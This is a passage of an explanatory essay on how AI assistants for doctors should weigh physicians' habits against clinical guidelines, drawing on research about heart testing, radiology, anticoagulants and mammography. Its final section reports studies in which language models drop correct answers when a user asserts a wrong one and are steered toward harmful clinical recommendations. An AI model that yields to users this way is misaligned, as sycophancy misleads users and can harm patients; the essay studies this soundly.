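Anthropic treats harm to others differently. It compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect other people. Dr A's patients come closer to this case than the man ordering dinner, who falls under the first rule. The comparison with safety codes is imperfect for treating colds, because a doctor is licensed to make the decision and a guideline usually permits exceptions that a safety code would not.

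OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the companies intend their models to behave, and both companies admit that their models do not always meet those intentions. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German technology press article, quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec." Anthropic says that its constitution applies to its general-access models and does not fully fit some models it builds for specialized uses. Mowshowitz objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases.

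Dr A's case is one of the difficult ones. She is the user, she has the legal authority to prescribe, and she may know something about the patient that the assistant does not. The patient has more at stake but takes no part in the conversation. Warning her and leaving the decision to her respects her authority, but it protects the patient only if she takes the warning seriously. The assistant could also ask her whether the patient wants an antibiotic, and whether anyone has told him that his cold will probably clear up without one.

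## Whether departures from the standard are mistakes or knowledge

Dr A may have information about a patient that her assistant lacks, or she may be wrong. Finding out which would require knowing how her patients would have fared if she had decided differently, and her records do not contain that. Economists have partly solved this problem, mostly for decisions made in emergency rooms and X-ray departments.

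### Why the outcomes are missing

Suppose that 1,000 emergency patients look identical on paper. A doctor tests 100 of them for a blocked heart artery and finds a blockage in 20. A model trained on her test results learns that such patients have a 20% risk, and it recommends testing the other 900, expecting to find 180 more blockages. But the doctor had picked out the patients who were gray and sweating, which nobody recorded. Among the other 900, the true risk is 1%, so the tests would find nine blockages. The risk for the whole group is

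0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 1% = 2.9%,

about a seventh of the model's estimate. If the doctor had chosen her 100 patients at random, the model would have been right and she would have missed about 180 blockages. Her test results look the same either way.

Computer scientists and economists call this the selective labels problem, because a decision-maker's choices determine which cases have a known answer. Similarly, when a patient recovers after taking an antibiotic, nobody knows whether he would have recovered without it. A noise audit would not help, because its written cases exclude private information.

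Researchers can test whether doctors use information a model lacks by studying patients the model cannot distinguish. Suppose 100 such patients arrive and 10 of them will need hospital treatment. A doctor admits 20 of the 100, including six of those 10. If she had chosen at random, she would have included about two, so she is probably using information the model lacks. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) applies this idea to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which uses nine inputs to identify patients with bleeding in the upper gut who may need hospital treatment. It reports suggestive evidence that emergency doctors use information outside those nine inputs. A model with more inputs might capture some of that information.

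Having private information does not make a doctor right overall. The doctor in the example also admitted 14 patients who did not need admission and sent home four who did. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023), which develops a formal test of this kind, notes that experts rarely outperformed algorithms in earlier research but may still know things the algorithms do not. A doctor's departures from a standard can therefore reflect both knowledge and mistakes, and researchers need patients' outcomes to tell them apart.

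### Which emergency patients doctors test for a heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used outcomes in this way to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. A doctor can order a stress test, which often means monitoring the patient's heart while they walk on a treadmill, or a catheterization, in which a cardiologist threads a tube to the heart and can open a blockage with a stent. According to an appendix to the paper (Mullainathan and Obermeyer 2021), a stress test costs around $4,000, while catheterization costs nearly $30,000 and carries a small risk of serious complications such as stroke.

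The data covered 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked teaching hospital between 2010 and 2015. The researchers left out patients aged 80 or over and others whose poor health made invasive treatment unsuitable. Doctors tested patients after 2.9% of visits. Of those tests, 14.6% led to a stent or open-heart surgery, which the researchers counted as a positive result.

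They trained a model on a random 75% of the patients to predict which tests would be positive. It used 16,405 facts available at the start of a visit, such as earlier diagnoses, past lab results and the symptom the triage nurse wrote down. They then used the remaining patients to see where the doctors' decisions did not match the predicted risk and what happened to those patients afterwards.

Testing cost an average of $89,714 for each year of life it saved, well below the $150,000 that analysts often accept, but the cost varied widely among patients. The table divides the tested patients into fifths by predicted risk. Its last column gives the testing rate among all patients in the same range of risk.

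| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per life-year | Testing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

The hospital would have eliminated 62% of the tests by dropping those that predictably cost more than $150,000 per life-year. The results of these tests suggest that doctors were not acting on warning signs missing from the model's data, since more of the tests would then have come back positive.

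The doctors may still have had legal or financial reasons for their decisions. Missed heart attacks are still the top malpractice claim, according to *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a set of slides by Obermeyer and Mullainathan. A doctor might protect herself from such a claim by ordering a test she expects to be negative, and hospitals may earn money from testing. These incentives could explain why doctors test too many people, but not why they would leave high-risk patients untested.

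### High-risk patients who went untested

Doctors tested only 38.3% of the patients in the highest range of risk, but this alone does not mean they were wrong to leave the rest untested. The held-out data contained 266 positive tests. Taken at face value, the model's predictions implied another 2,738 among the high-risk patients whom doctors had not tested, which the researchers show is implausibly many.

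Mullainathan and Obermeyer used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, to see what the doctors might have known. Doctors see these tracings during the visit, but the main model did not use them. Among patients with the same predicted risk, several features of the tracing predicted both whom the doctors would test and whose test would be positive, so the doctors were using the ECG well. In a new model that included the tracings, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients and for all the highest-risk untested patients. A developer who treated each disagreement with the first model as a mistake would have counted many sound decisions as errors. Doctors also see more than the ECG, and they may learn more from how a patient looks or talks.

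The researchers therefore judged the untested patients by what happened to them over the next 30 days rather than by predictions. They counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and delayed diagnoses of heart attack confirmed by a troponin test, which detects damaged heart muscle from a blood sample. Among all eligible untested patients, 1.1% had such an event. Clinical rules recommend considering a test when the risk is above 2%, so the doctors were right not to test most people.

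In the two highest of ten risk groups, however, 8.3% of untested patients had an event. In the highest group, 15.6% did, although that group made up only 0.15% of untested patients, or fewer than 100 visits in the held-out data. The true rates may be somewhat higher, because the researchers could see nonfatal events only if the patient returned to the same health system.

These patients were at high risk, and their ages suggest that doctors had not judged them too frail for treatment. The untested patients whom the model flagged were 58.5 years old on average, close to the average of 57.8 for tested patients. Patients with a recorded reason not to treat them were older, averaging 68.5.

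Doctors order an ECG for anyone they suspect of having a blockage, including people too frail for a stent, because it guides other treatment. The researchers therefore also looked at patients without an ECG, whose doctors probably did not suspect a blockage. In the top quarter of predicted risk, 7.5% of all untested patients had an event, compared with 4.3% of those without an ECG. The lower figure suggests that some of the doctors' decisions did reflect knowledge about risk or suitability for treatment. But 4.3% is still more than twice the 2% threshold, and these patients' doctors apparently had not considered a heart problem.

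### What happened on shifts that tested more

High event rates do not prove that a test would have helped. Ideally, researchers would test some high-risk patients at random. Mullainathan and Obermeyer instead used chance differences between triage shifts. Triage nurses influence what the doctor notices, for example by mentioning that a patient with chest pain is sweating, so some shifts lead to more testing than others. Patients do not choose their shift with this in mind. After adjustment for the time and date, patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts were similar in age, sex, income and risk factors for heart disease, and their predicted risk differed very little.

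Across all patients, arriving on a shift that tested more made no significant difference to health. But in the highest-risk group, one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points lower among patients who arrived on the highest-testing shifts than among those who arrived on the lowest-testing ones, a reduction of about a third.

Testing is the more likely explanation for the lives saved, because a triage team that saved lives in other ways should have helped lower-risk patients too, and those patients did not benefit. Skilled nurses might still help mainly the sickest patients. The comparison also provides no evidence about patients whom no shift would have tested, some of whom may have had a good reason not to be tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore do not recommend testing every high-risk patient. Their most cautious simulation raises the testing rate in the highest-risk group from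 18.1% to 32.3%, the rate on the highest-testing quarter of shifts.

For every 1,000 tests the hospital performed, this simulation adds 156 and the cost-effectiveness rule removes 624, leaving 532. Testing falls by 47%, yet 29% of the remaining tests go to patients the doctors had not tested. The researchers found the same two problems in national Medicare data, though those records had no ECGs or triage shifts that could be used to check for private information.

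### The facts that doctors leave out

An error in predicting risk would explain why the same doctors both overtest and undertest. To identify the kind of error, Mullainathan and Obermeyer built a series of models, each using more facts about the patient than the last. The model that best predicted actual blockages used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted whom the doctors would test used 49. The extra information in the larger model helped predict which tests would be positive but had no detectable relation to the doctors' choices.

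For the most part, the doctors gave sensible weight to the facts they used, but they tested patients with chest pain 16 percentage points more often than other patients at the same predicted risk. Chest pain is a real warning sign, but doctors seem to react to it more strongly than the risk justifies because it is the textbook symptom of a heart attack. They also gave too little weight to past lab results and vital signs, which are harder to take in at a glance. These findings are suggestive, since a recorded symptom may accompany something the doctors saw and the researchers could not.

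An assistant trained to predict doctors' orders would tend to learn the smaller model. Even with all 16,405 facts available, it could learn to ignore most of the useful ones, because they do not help predict what the doctor will do. It would also learn to give too much weight to chest pain.

Doctors with more experience were better at choosing whom to test. With each additional year since residency, they tested the lowest-risk patients 2.8% less and the highest-risk patients 1.1% more. This correlation doesn't establish that experience improves judgment, since less accurate doctors may leave emergency work sooner. It still gives an assistant some reason to defer more to a veteran than to a recent graduate, but years of practice are a crude guide to whether any particular habit is sound.

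### Why moving a heavy tester toward the average can fail

If a doctor tests too much, an assistant that brings her closer to her colleagues is likely to cut useful tests along with wasteful ones. The lowest-testing quarter of triage shifts tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the highest-testing quarter, a saving a hospital would want. But they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. The lowest-testing shifts therefore did low-value tests 87% less often and high-value tests 82% less often.

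There are far more lowest-risk patients, so a hospital that looked only at totals would see a large saving and miss that doctors had also cut most of the tests with the best chance of finding a blockage. When doctors cut back, they cut the tests they believe are least useful, and these doctors were partly wrong about which tests those were.

Partial pooling of doctors' testing rates would not correct a doctor's choice of which patients to test either. A developer could pool separate rates for each kind of patient, but the result would still contain errors common among her colleagues, such as the overreaction to chest pain.

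*The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) also distinguishes how readily doctors order scans from how well they choose whom to scan. According to Mullainathan and Obermeyer, the study identifies under-testing by comparing doctors' decisions with predicted risk, which assumes that the researcher's model is accurate even given what the doctor knows. The ECG results show why this assumption can fail.

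Childbirth is a similar case. *Diagnosing Expertise* (Currie and MacLeod, 2016) separates a doctor's skill in performing cesarean sections from her judgment about who needs one. Doctors with better surgical skill perform more cesareans on low-risk and high-risk mothers alike, so a high rate is not in itself a sign of poor judgment. Doctors with better judgment perform fewer on low-risk mothers and more on high-risk ones, and Currie and MacLeod show that this shift improves birth outcomes. A doctor whose judgment improved in this way could still perform the same total number as before, so an assistant that tracked only her total would record no improvement.

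### Skill and caution among radiologists

Lowering a doctor's diagnosis rate may harm her patients, even when that rate is unusually high. The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu studied radiologists whose rates of diagnosing pneumonia from chest X-rays varied widely. Radiologists may differ in skill, meaning how well they distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, and in threshold, meaning how suspicious an X-ray must look before they diagnose pneumonia.

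The researchers could separate the two because radiologists receive their cases almost at random, depending largely on who is working when the X-ray comes in. Over many cases, each radiologist should therefore have about the same share of patients with pneumonia. When a radiologist misses a case, the patient sometimes gets worse and another doctor makes the diagnosis. The researchers could use these later diagnoses to measure each radiologist's rate of missed cases, alongside her diagnosis rate.

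An invented example shows how to judge skill from these numbers. Three radiologists each read 1,000 X-rays, and each has 100 patients with pneumonia. Missing a case of pneumonia does six times as much harm as diagnosing it in a healthy patient, so the last column counts each missed case as six and each false alarm as one.

| Radiologist | Diagnoses | Missed cases | False alarms | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
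| Dr D | 120 | 20 | 40 | 160 |
| Dr E | 200 | 10 | 110 | 170 |
| Dr F | 200 | 30 | 130 | 310 |
| Dr F, limited to 120 diagnoses | 120 | 45 | 65 | 335 |

Dr E could be as skilled as Dr D and simply more cautious, since she diagnoses more people and misses fewer cases. Dr F diagnoses more people than Dr D and still misses more cases, so she must be less skilled. If she were as skilled as Dr D and only more cautious, she would catch every case that Dr D catches and perhaps some others. This inference depends on patients being randomly assigned, because otherwise Dr F might just have had sicker patients.

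SIEPR, the Stanford economic policy institute where Chan and Gentzkow are senior fellows, reports that the real data covered more than 4 million potential pneumonia cases and that skill accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in missed cases. Most of that variation therefore did not come from how cautious radiologists chose to be.

Skill also affects how cautious radiologists are. Microeconomic Insights' *The role of diagnostic skill* explains that the radiologists seem to regard a missed pneumonia as worse than a false alarm, which leads the less skilled ones to diagnose more people. A radiologist who knows she may overlook something has good reason to lean toward a diagnosis when she is unsure.

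The last row of the table shows why a uniform rule can do harm. If Dr F's hospital limits her to Dr D's 120 diagnoses, she has to drop the 80 she is least sure of. She avoids 65 false alarms but misses 15 more pneumonias, and total harm rises from 310 to 335. Her high rate was a reasonable response to her limited skill. An assistant that held her to the standard rate would remove her protection against missed pneumonias without helping her read X-rays better.

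Unlike Dr F, the emergency doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model do not know that their judgments of risk are inaccurate, so they make no allowance for it. Someone who looked only at testing rates could not tell an unrecognized mistake from a sensible precaution.

Dr F would gain more from help in telling sick patients from healthy ones, but an assistant that only adds its own reading of the X-ray may not help much. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although contextual information did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, but when a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow, they have one piece of evidence,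 not two. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give each case either to the radiologist or to the AI.

### When a habit counts as an error

A doctor's clinical habit is an error if deciding differently, with the skill and information she has, would leave her patients better off by their own values. By this definition, Dr F's caution is not an error, but ordering a test that predictably finds nothing is, unless the patient gets something else he wants from it. In preference-sensitive care, health outcomes alone therefore cannot show whether a habit is an error.

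The evidence required depends on the decision. For tests that a doctor orders too often, her own results may be enough, because they show how rarely she finds anything. For tests she fails to order, someone has to follow the untested patients and rule out good reasons for not testing them. Treatment is harder to judge, because treated patients have to be compared with similar patients who went untreated for a reason unrelated to how ill they were.

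Such a comparison could distinguish Dr A from Dr B, even though their records look the same. Suppose each works at a walk-in clinic where patients see whichever doctor is free, alongside a colleague who seldom prescribes antibiotics for colds. If the colleague's patients at Dr A's clinic recover as well as Dr A's, the extra prescriptions probably do little good. At Dr B's clinic, where many patients need the drug, the colleague's patients should do worse than Dr B's. The comparison works even if nobody learns what Dr B notices about her patients.

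However, if going without the drug raised the rate of serious complications from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 patients per doctor for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Few doctors treat that many colds in a short time. Mullainathan and Obermeyer likewise found errors by combining the decisions of a whole hospital's doctors, and did not identify which doctors made them.

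An assistant will therefore usually have good evidence about a kind of habit but much less about a particular doctor. If studies of many doctors show that prescribing at Dr A's rate does not help patients like hers, the assistant has grounds to stop suggesting that rate by default, while still letting her explain how a given patient differs. The same comparison can also provide evidence against following the guideline, if the guideline is wrong for a doctor's patients.

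## Whether the standards are good enough to follow

An assistant that holds a doctor to a guideline helps her patients only if the guideline is right for them. Researchers who study adherence usually assume that it is. The economists Jason Abaluck and Leila Agha and three colleagues tested this assumption for a well-known stroke-prevention guideline. Between 2020 and 2022 they concluded that doctors should follow it more strictly, but by 2025 they had concluded that following it strictly could be worse than choosing patients at random.

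### The CHADS2 score

Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that about one in four adults over 40 will develop. It makes a stroke five times as likely, and about 5% of untreated patients have one each year. Warfarin (an anticoagulant, or "blood thinner") prevents about two-thirds of these strokes but more than doubles the risk of major bleeding, which can be fatal. Doctors therefore have to decide which patients would gain enough to justify the risk.

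The CHADS2 score predicts a patient's risk of stroke. It gives one point each for congestive heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. In 2006 the American College of Cardiology recommended an anticoagulant for patients with two or more points, aspirin for those with none, and either for those with one. A 78-year-old with diabetes scores two and so qualifies for an anticoagulant such as warfarin even if he falls often, because the score doesn't estimate how much the drug might harm him.

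*Mastering the Art of Cookbook Medicine* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) studied about 113,000 American veterans with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation and the nearly 5,800 physicians who treated them between 2002 and 2013. It used the physicians' notes to find when each one first mentioned the stroke-risk score. Before that, physicians prescribed anticoagulants to about half their patients, almost regardless of score. Afterwards, the share of patients prescribed them fell by 4.9 percentage points among low-scoring patients and rose by 1.6 points among high-scoring ones. Physicians still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

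To judge those departures, the team needed to know how much each patient would have gained from the drug. They used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to analyze eight trials that had randomly assigned patients to get an anticoagulant or not. The method repeatedly splits the trial patients by traits such as age, weight and blood pressure to find groups in which the drug's effect differs, and then averages over many such splits. Within each group, the effect is the stroke rate with the drug minus the rate without it. The team checked that estimates from some trials predicted the results of others, then applied the estimates to the veterans.

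### Why stricter adherence first looked better

The team renamed the paper *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* and revised it in July 2021. In that version, physicians treated 49.8% of the veterans and prevented 49.8% of the strokes that treating everyone would have prevented, which is no better than choosing patients at random. Giving the same number of prescriptions to the patients with the highest CHADS2 scores would have prevented 59% of those strokes, or 18% more than the physicians did. A new rule based on all of the causal forest's estimates for strokes would have prevented 62%, or 24% more. The 24% in the paper's abstract is therefore the gain from this new rule, which no doctor had. The gain from following the existing guideline was smaller.

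The estimates changed from version to version. The table shows how many more strokes each rule would have prevented than the physicians did, for the same amount of bleeding. Abaluck and colleagues made the last of these revisions in November 2022.

| Version | Bleeding the drug adds | Strict use of CHADS2 | Best new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Varies between patients | 13% more | 47% more |
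| July 2021 | Same for every patient | 18% more | 24% more |
| November 2022 | Same for every patient | 14% more | 22% more |

The team considered whether the physicians might have known something the trials had not recorded. They added facts from the veterans' records that could make warfarin riskier, such as dizziness, past fractures, liver disease and earlier bleeding, but these explained very little of who got treated. Patients' wishes were an unlikely explanation too, since 93% of the patients offered warfarin in an earlier study had accepted it. In a 2003 survey, physicians' estimates of how often warfarin causes bleeding in the brain were more than ten times too high. Abaluck and colleagues concluded that most departures from the guideline made patients worse off.

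That conclusion assumed that the drug added 1.9 percentage points of bleeding risk for everyone. In 2020 the team had predicted that the added risk would range from 1.0 to 3.8 points for most patients, depending on age and race, and the predictions had held up across trials. The team assumed a uniform risk because they could no longer confirm any variation with the revised method of 2021. If that assumption is true, doctors should treat the patients with the most strokes to prevent, and CHADS2 ranks patients in roughly that order. But major bleeds were rare in the trials, so the team could have missed large differences in how much the drug harmed different patients.

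### What changed in 2025

In the slides *Are Guidelines Worth Following?*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2025) dropped that assumption. The trials included only about 4,700 patients, and researchers tend to leave high-risk people out of such trials. About 2.7% of the trial patients who went without an anticoagulant had a major bleed, while the predicted risk for the veterans averaged 5.0%. Veterans who stood to gain more from the drug also tended to have a higher risk of bleeding before they took it (a correlation of about 0.4).

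A doctor should prescribe the drug when

*s* > β*b*,

where *s* is the chance that it prevents a stroke, *b* is the chance that it causes a major bleed, and β is how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. The trials give good estimates of *s* but poor ones of *b*. The team therefore considered two possibilities. The added bleeding might be unrelated to the benefit, or it might be proportional to the patient's existing risk of bleeding.

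In an invented example, the drug would prevent a stroke in 6% of 1,000 frail patients and 3% of 1,000 healthier ones. Without it, 8% of the frail patients and 2% of the healthier ones would have a major bleed. On average, the drug causes a bleed in 2% of the people who take it. If this added risk is unrelated to benefit, it is 2% for both groups. If it is proportional to existing bleeding risk, it is 3.2% for the frail patients and 0.8% for the healthier ones. Each policy in the table prevents 45 strokes.

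| Who gets the drug | Patients treated | Bleeds caused if harm is unrelated to benefit | Bleeds caused if harm is proportional to risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of each group | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Frail patients first, as a stroke score would suggest | 750 | 15 | 24 |
| Healthier patients first | 1,250 | 25 | 16 |

Ranking patients by stroke risk is the best of these policies in one case and the worst in the other. The team found the same pattern in the real data. CHADS2 could do worse than random treatment, and so could its successor, CHA2DS2-VASc, which adds vascular disease and gives more weight to age. Even a rule designed to be ideal under one assumption did only slightly better than random if the other was true.

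Physicians had seemed irrational for not treating frail patients with high scores, but they may have been weighing the risk of bleeding, which the score ignores. The team estimated how physicians responded to stroke benefit and bleeding risk, then simulated a population of physicians. None of them beat strict use of CHADS2 if the bleeding added by treatment is unrelated to its benefit, but more than 90% did if it is proportional to a patient's existing bleeding risk. More than 90% also beat it when the team judged each approach by whichever assumption made it look worse.

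Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. When the team compared trials, the drug did not clearly add more bleeding in those where untreated patients bled more, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a strong relationship. Within the trials, patients with a higher predicted risk bled more often if they took an anticoagulant. This favors proportional harm, but the predictions failed for patients who did not take the drug, so they may not be reliable.

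The team also designed a cautious guideline for this situation, which makes the worse of the two possible results as good as it can be. It selects the patients with the most strokes to prevent, while keeping their average bleeding risk equal to that of all patients, so the total bleeding it causes is about the same under either assumption.

Finally, the team looked at what physicians would do collectively by pooling the order in which they seemed to prioritize their own patients, ignoring how often each one prescribed. According to Chan, a team member, treating patients in this pooled order did better than strictly following the known guidelines when judged by the worst case. The slides describe this approach as "as yet unproven" to improve outcomes. The result strengthens the case for using colleagues' records as well as guidelines when an assistant advises a doctor. It doesn't support copying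 one physician's record, because pooling removes the individual differences that a personalized assistant would learn.

Other research supports the physicians' caution about frail patients. In *Overestimation of anticoagulant benefit in patients with atrial fibrillation*, Shah, van Walraven and colleagues used 12 trials with 7,933 patients to check how American guidelines calculate the benefit of anticoagulants. The guidelines' method does not account for the chance that a patient will die of something else before having a stroke. Over three years, it overstated the benefit by 91% for the tenth of patients with the shortest life expectancy and understated it by 42% for the tenth with the longest. Over one year, the typical estimate was about right, so the error matters mainly when doctors plan several years ahead.

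Most patients in the veterans' study who got an anticoagulant got warfarin, and newer drugs may cause less bleeding. But an average result can mislead doctors about frail patients. *Patient-centered evaluation of anticoagulation in atrial fibrillation* (Shoji, 2026) weighted outcomes by their importance to patients and found that patients on newer anticoagulants had 1.1 fewer bad outcomes per 100 than patients on warfarin. Among 5,913 frail participants, those on the newer drugs had 0.5 more per 100 than those on warfarin, with a margin of error from 1.4 fewer to 2.4 more.

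The team's earlier conclusion is still in circulation. The National Bureau of Economic Research's web page for *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* has the abstract with the 24% figure. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) cites the team's work to support the claim that many high-risk patients go without warfarin because of an overemphasis on the risk of bleeding. Doctors may overestimate that risk, but a score that leaves it out may still be a poor guide. An assistant that retrieved only the old abstract would advise strict adherence with more confidence than the researchers now have.

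### When a doctor with more information does better

Charles Manski, the economist who argued that a better-informed clinician can match or beat a guideline, had questioned strict adherence before the team began publishing. In VoxEU's *Improving patient care using clinical guidelines and judgement*, he notes that many medical commentators urge doctors to follow guidelines, but that no analysis of patients' welfare shows that this works better than leaving decisions to individual clinicians. The 2020 to 2022 versions came close to such an analysis for one guideline, but the result later failed to hold when one assumption changed.

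He argues that a clinician who sees a fact the guideline leaves out can decide separately for patients with and without it, or ignore it and follow the guideline. The extra fact therefore can't make her decisions worse on average, provided she predicts the results correctly.

Suppose 100 patients have the same CHADS2 score, which does not count falls, and half of them fall often. Warfarin has a net benefit of 4 units for a patient who is steady on his feet and −2 units for one who often falls. A doctor who follows a guideline to treat everyone achieves an average net benefit of 1 unit across the 100 patients, while a doctor who treats only the steady patients achieves 2.

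Now suppose that she recognizes each kind of patient correctly only with probability *p*. Her average is

½ × 4*p* − ½ × 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1,

which exceeds the guideline's 1 unit only if *p* is above two-thirds. If she is right 60% of the time, she has real private information and would still do better to follow the guideline.

*Improving Clinical Guidelines and Decisions under Uncertainty* (Manski 2017) acknowledges that clinical judgment is imperfect, but also criticizes some of the research methods behind evidence-based medicine. The evidence on anticoagulants gives reasons to doubt doctors' predictions. Doctors in the survey greatly overestimated bleeding. Abaluck and colleagues also cite research showing that doctors prescribed differently if another of their patients on the drug had recently bled, although one patient's bleed reveals almost nothing about the next patient's risk.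 An assistant trained on such a doctor's record would learn this reaction along with her sound observations about frailty.

An assistant could help more by asking the doctor for facts about her patient, such as whether he falls, and telling her how often people like him bleed on the drug and how uncertain that figure is. This uses her private information without relying on her to turn it into a probability, which she seems to do badly.

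### Does it help if doctors disagree?

Sometimes neither the doctor nor the guideline panel can estimate probabilities reliably. *Personalized patient care under uncertainty* (2024) defines uncertainty as a situation in which evidence and medical knowledge may not be enough to give precise probabilities. Manski argues that a health system can then reasonably treat similar patients differently. Investors likewise diversify because they don't know which stock will do well.

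One criterion he discusses is minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best available choice would have. In the example of frail and healthier patients, treating the frail first causes 8 more bleeds than necessary if harm is proportional to risk. Treating the healthier first causes 10 more than necessary if harm is unrelated to benefit. Treating a random half of each group causes 4 more than necessary in the first case and 5 more in the second, so its largest possible regret is the smallest of the three. Disagreement between doctors could provide similar protection if about half of them favored each approach.

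In the earlier argument about noise, the five doctors were choosing a dose, and doses can be averaged, so it does not contradict this point. A choice between giving a drug and withholding it cannot be averaged, so a health system can hedge only by treating some patients and not others. Hedging protects the population but does little for the individual patient, who either gets the drug or doesn't and may reasonably want his doctor's best guess.

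Manski also argues that varied treatment produces evidence, because doctors can compare the results and adopt whatever works better. The veterans' data are a good test of this because thousands of physicians treated about half of more than 100,000 patients, with little regard to the score, which created more variation than any trial could. But doctors could not tell from this variation how well the drug worked. When Abaluck and colleagues compared treated and untreated veterans and adjusted for their recorded traits, the treated ones had slightly more strokes on average, although trials had shown that the drug prevents most strokes. Physicians had apparently given it to patients who were already more likely to have a stroke.

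The records were also poor. At one veterans' hospital, the team found that 40% of patients whose diagnosis codes indicated a current stroke had only had one in the past. It was hard to learn from the variation because treatment was not assigned by chance and results were not reliably recorded. Mullainathan and Obermeyer learned more from the variation between triage shifts because patients arrived on one shift or another largely by chance and the hospital knew who had died.

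A planned comparison can settle such a question in a few years. American and European guidelines advised doctors to consider anticoagulants for patients at intermediate risk of stroke but did not clearly recommend them, because no randomized trials had studied this group. According to epocrates' *ESC Congress 2026* (2026), a medical news summary, the SINGLE-AF trial has now found that newer anticoagulants reduced blood clots in these patients without a clear increase in major bleeding.

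An assistant that copies each doctor's habits would preserve the uninformative kind of variation, because each doctor would still choose which patients get which treatment. A hospital could learn more by using an assistant that serves many doctors. Where a guideline leaves the choice open, the assistant could randomly vary its default suggestion and record what happens, if patients and an ethics committee had agreed. Doctors could still choose otherwise.

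Some disagreements about treatment matter too little to be worth settling. *Flexible Near Optimal Policies under Model Uncertainty* (2026) used a mathematical model to find sets of treatment plans for high blood pressure that are all nearly as good as the best one. The best and worst plans within these sets differed by an average of 0.0062 quality-adjusted life years (each equal to a year in full health), or about two days. Even the worst selection beat the 2017 American guidelines by 0.066 years, or about 24 days. Always choosing the plan with the fewest changes of medication lost about one day. If the model is right, an assistant could follow a doctor's or patient's preference within such a set with almost no loss of health, and the patient would do better than under the guidelines.

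### A recommendation that changed twice

Experts have also withdrawn recommendations that doctors had widely adopted. For example, the 2006 guideline on atrial fibrillation recommended aspirin for the lowest-risk patients. Studies later showed that drugs of this kind do not effectively prevent the clots that atrial fibrillation causes, so Shah and colleagues counted trial patients on aspirin as untreated.

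Breast cancer screening affected many more people. Until 2009, the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts, recommended regular mammograms for women in their forties. It then stopped recommending them routinely for that age group. Randomized trials had shown a small benefit. Nelson and colleagues, who reviewed eight trials for the task force, estimated that screening reduced deaths from breast cancer by 15% among women aged 39 to 49. Few women of that age die of the disease, so 1,904 had to be invited for screening to prevent one death, compared with 1,339 women in their fifties and 377 in their sixties. The task force weighed this benefit against false alarms and unnecessary treatment. In 2024 it changed its advice again and recommended a mammogram every two years from the age of 40.

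Churchill and Lawler (2025), in *Government Recommendations and Health Behaviors*, measured what happened after the 2009 decision by comparing younger women with older ones, whose recommendation had not changed in the same way. Before the decision, 48.8% of women in their forties got mammograms. That rate fell by only 6% to 10%, or about three to five percentage points, so most doctors and patients evidently carried on as before. Women in their thirties, to whom the old recommendation had never applied, reacted more strongly. Their screening rate, which had been 12.6%, fell by up to 60%. The study also found signs that doctors diagnosed fewer early tumors that would never have caused harm, and that people became more confused about how to prevent cancer.

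An assistant trained on a doctor's record from before 2009 would have kept suggesting mammograms for women in their forties, and perhaps for some in their thirties. If it had followed the task force's advice instead, its suggestions would have changed for every doctor at once, in 2009 and again in 2024. Yet the trial results for women in their forties and fifties were not very different, and the line between the two groups depended largely on how the task force weighed a rare death against many false alarms. A woman of 45 may weigh them differently, so screening at her age is preference-sensitive care, and neither her doctor's habit nor the task force's latest threshold can settle the choice for her.

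## Whether personalized AI copies and strengthens its users' errors

An assistant could pick up Dr A's habit of prescribing antibiotics for colds from an opinion she states, a stored profile or her past orders. Researchers have tested opinions, profiles and past work separately, mostly outside medicine, and found effects of different sizes.

### When the user states an opinion

Language models often give up a correct answer when a user asserts a wrong one. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models on 499 philosophy questions and 500 law questions, each with one right answer among ten options. The models answered each question first on its own, then with an added sentence saying that the user strongly believed a particular wrong answer. That sentence lowered accuracy by an average of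 14 percentage points in philosophy and 15 in law. In philosophy, the drop ranged from 2 to 30 points across models.

Doctors usually give an assistant their reasoning as well as their opinion. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how a clinician's reasoning affects a model's answers. The study used 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 21 variants of eight models, some of which differed only in how much reasoning the model did before answering. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's lists attached and an instruction to carry out its own analysis. One version of the clinician's notes came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. Another left out the correct diagnosis and recommended next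 steps that could harm the patient.

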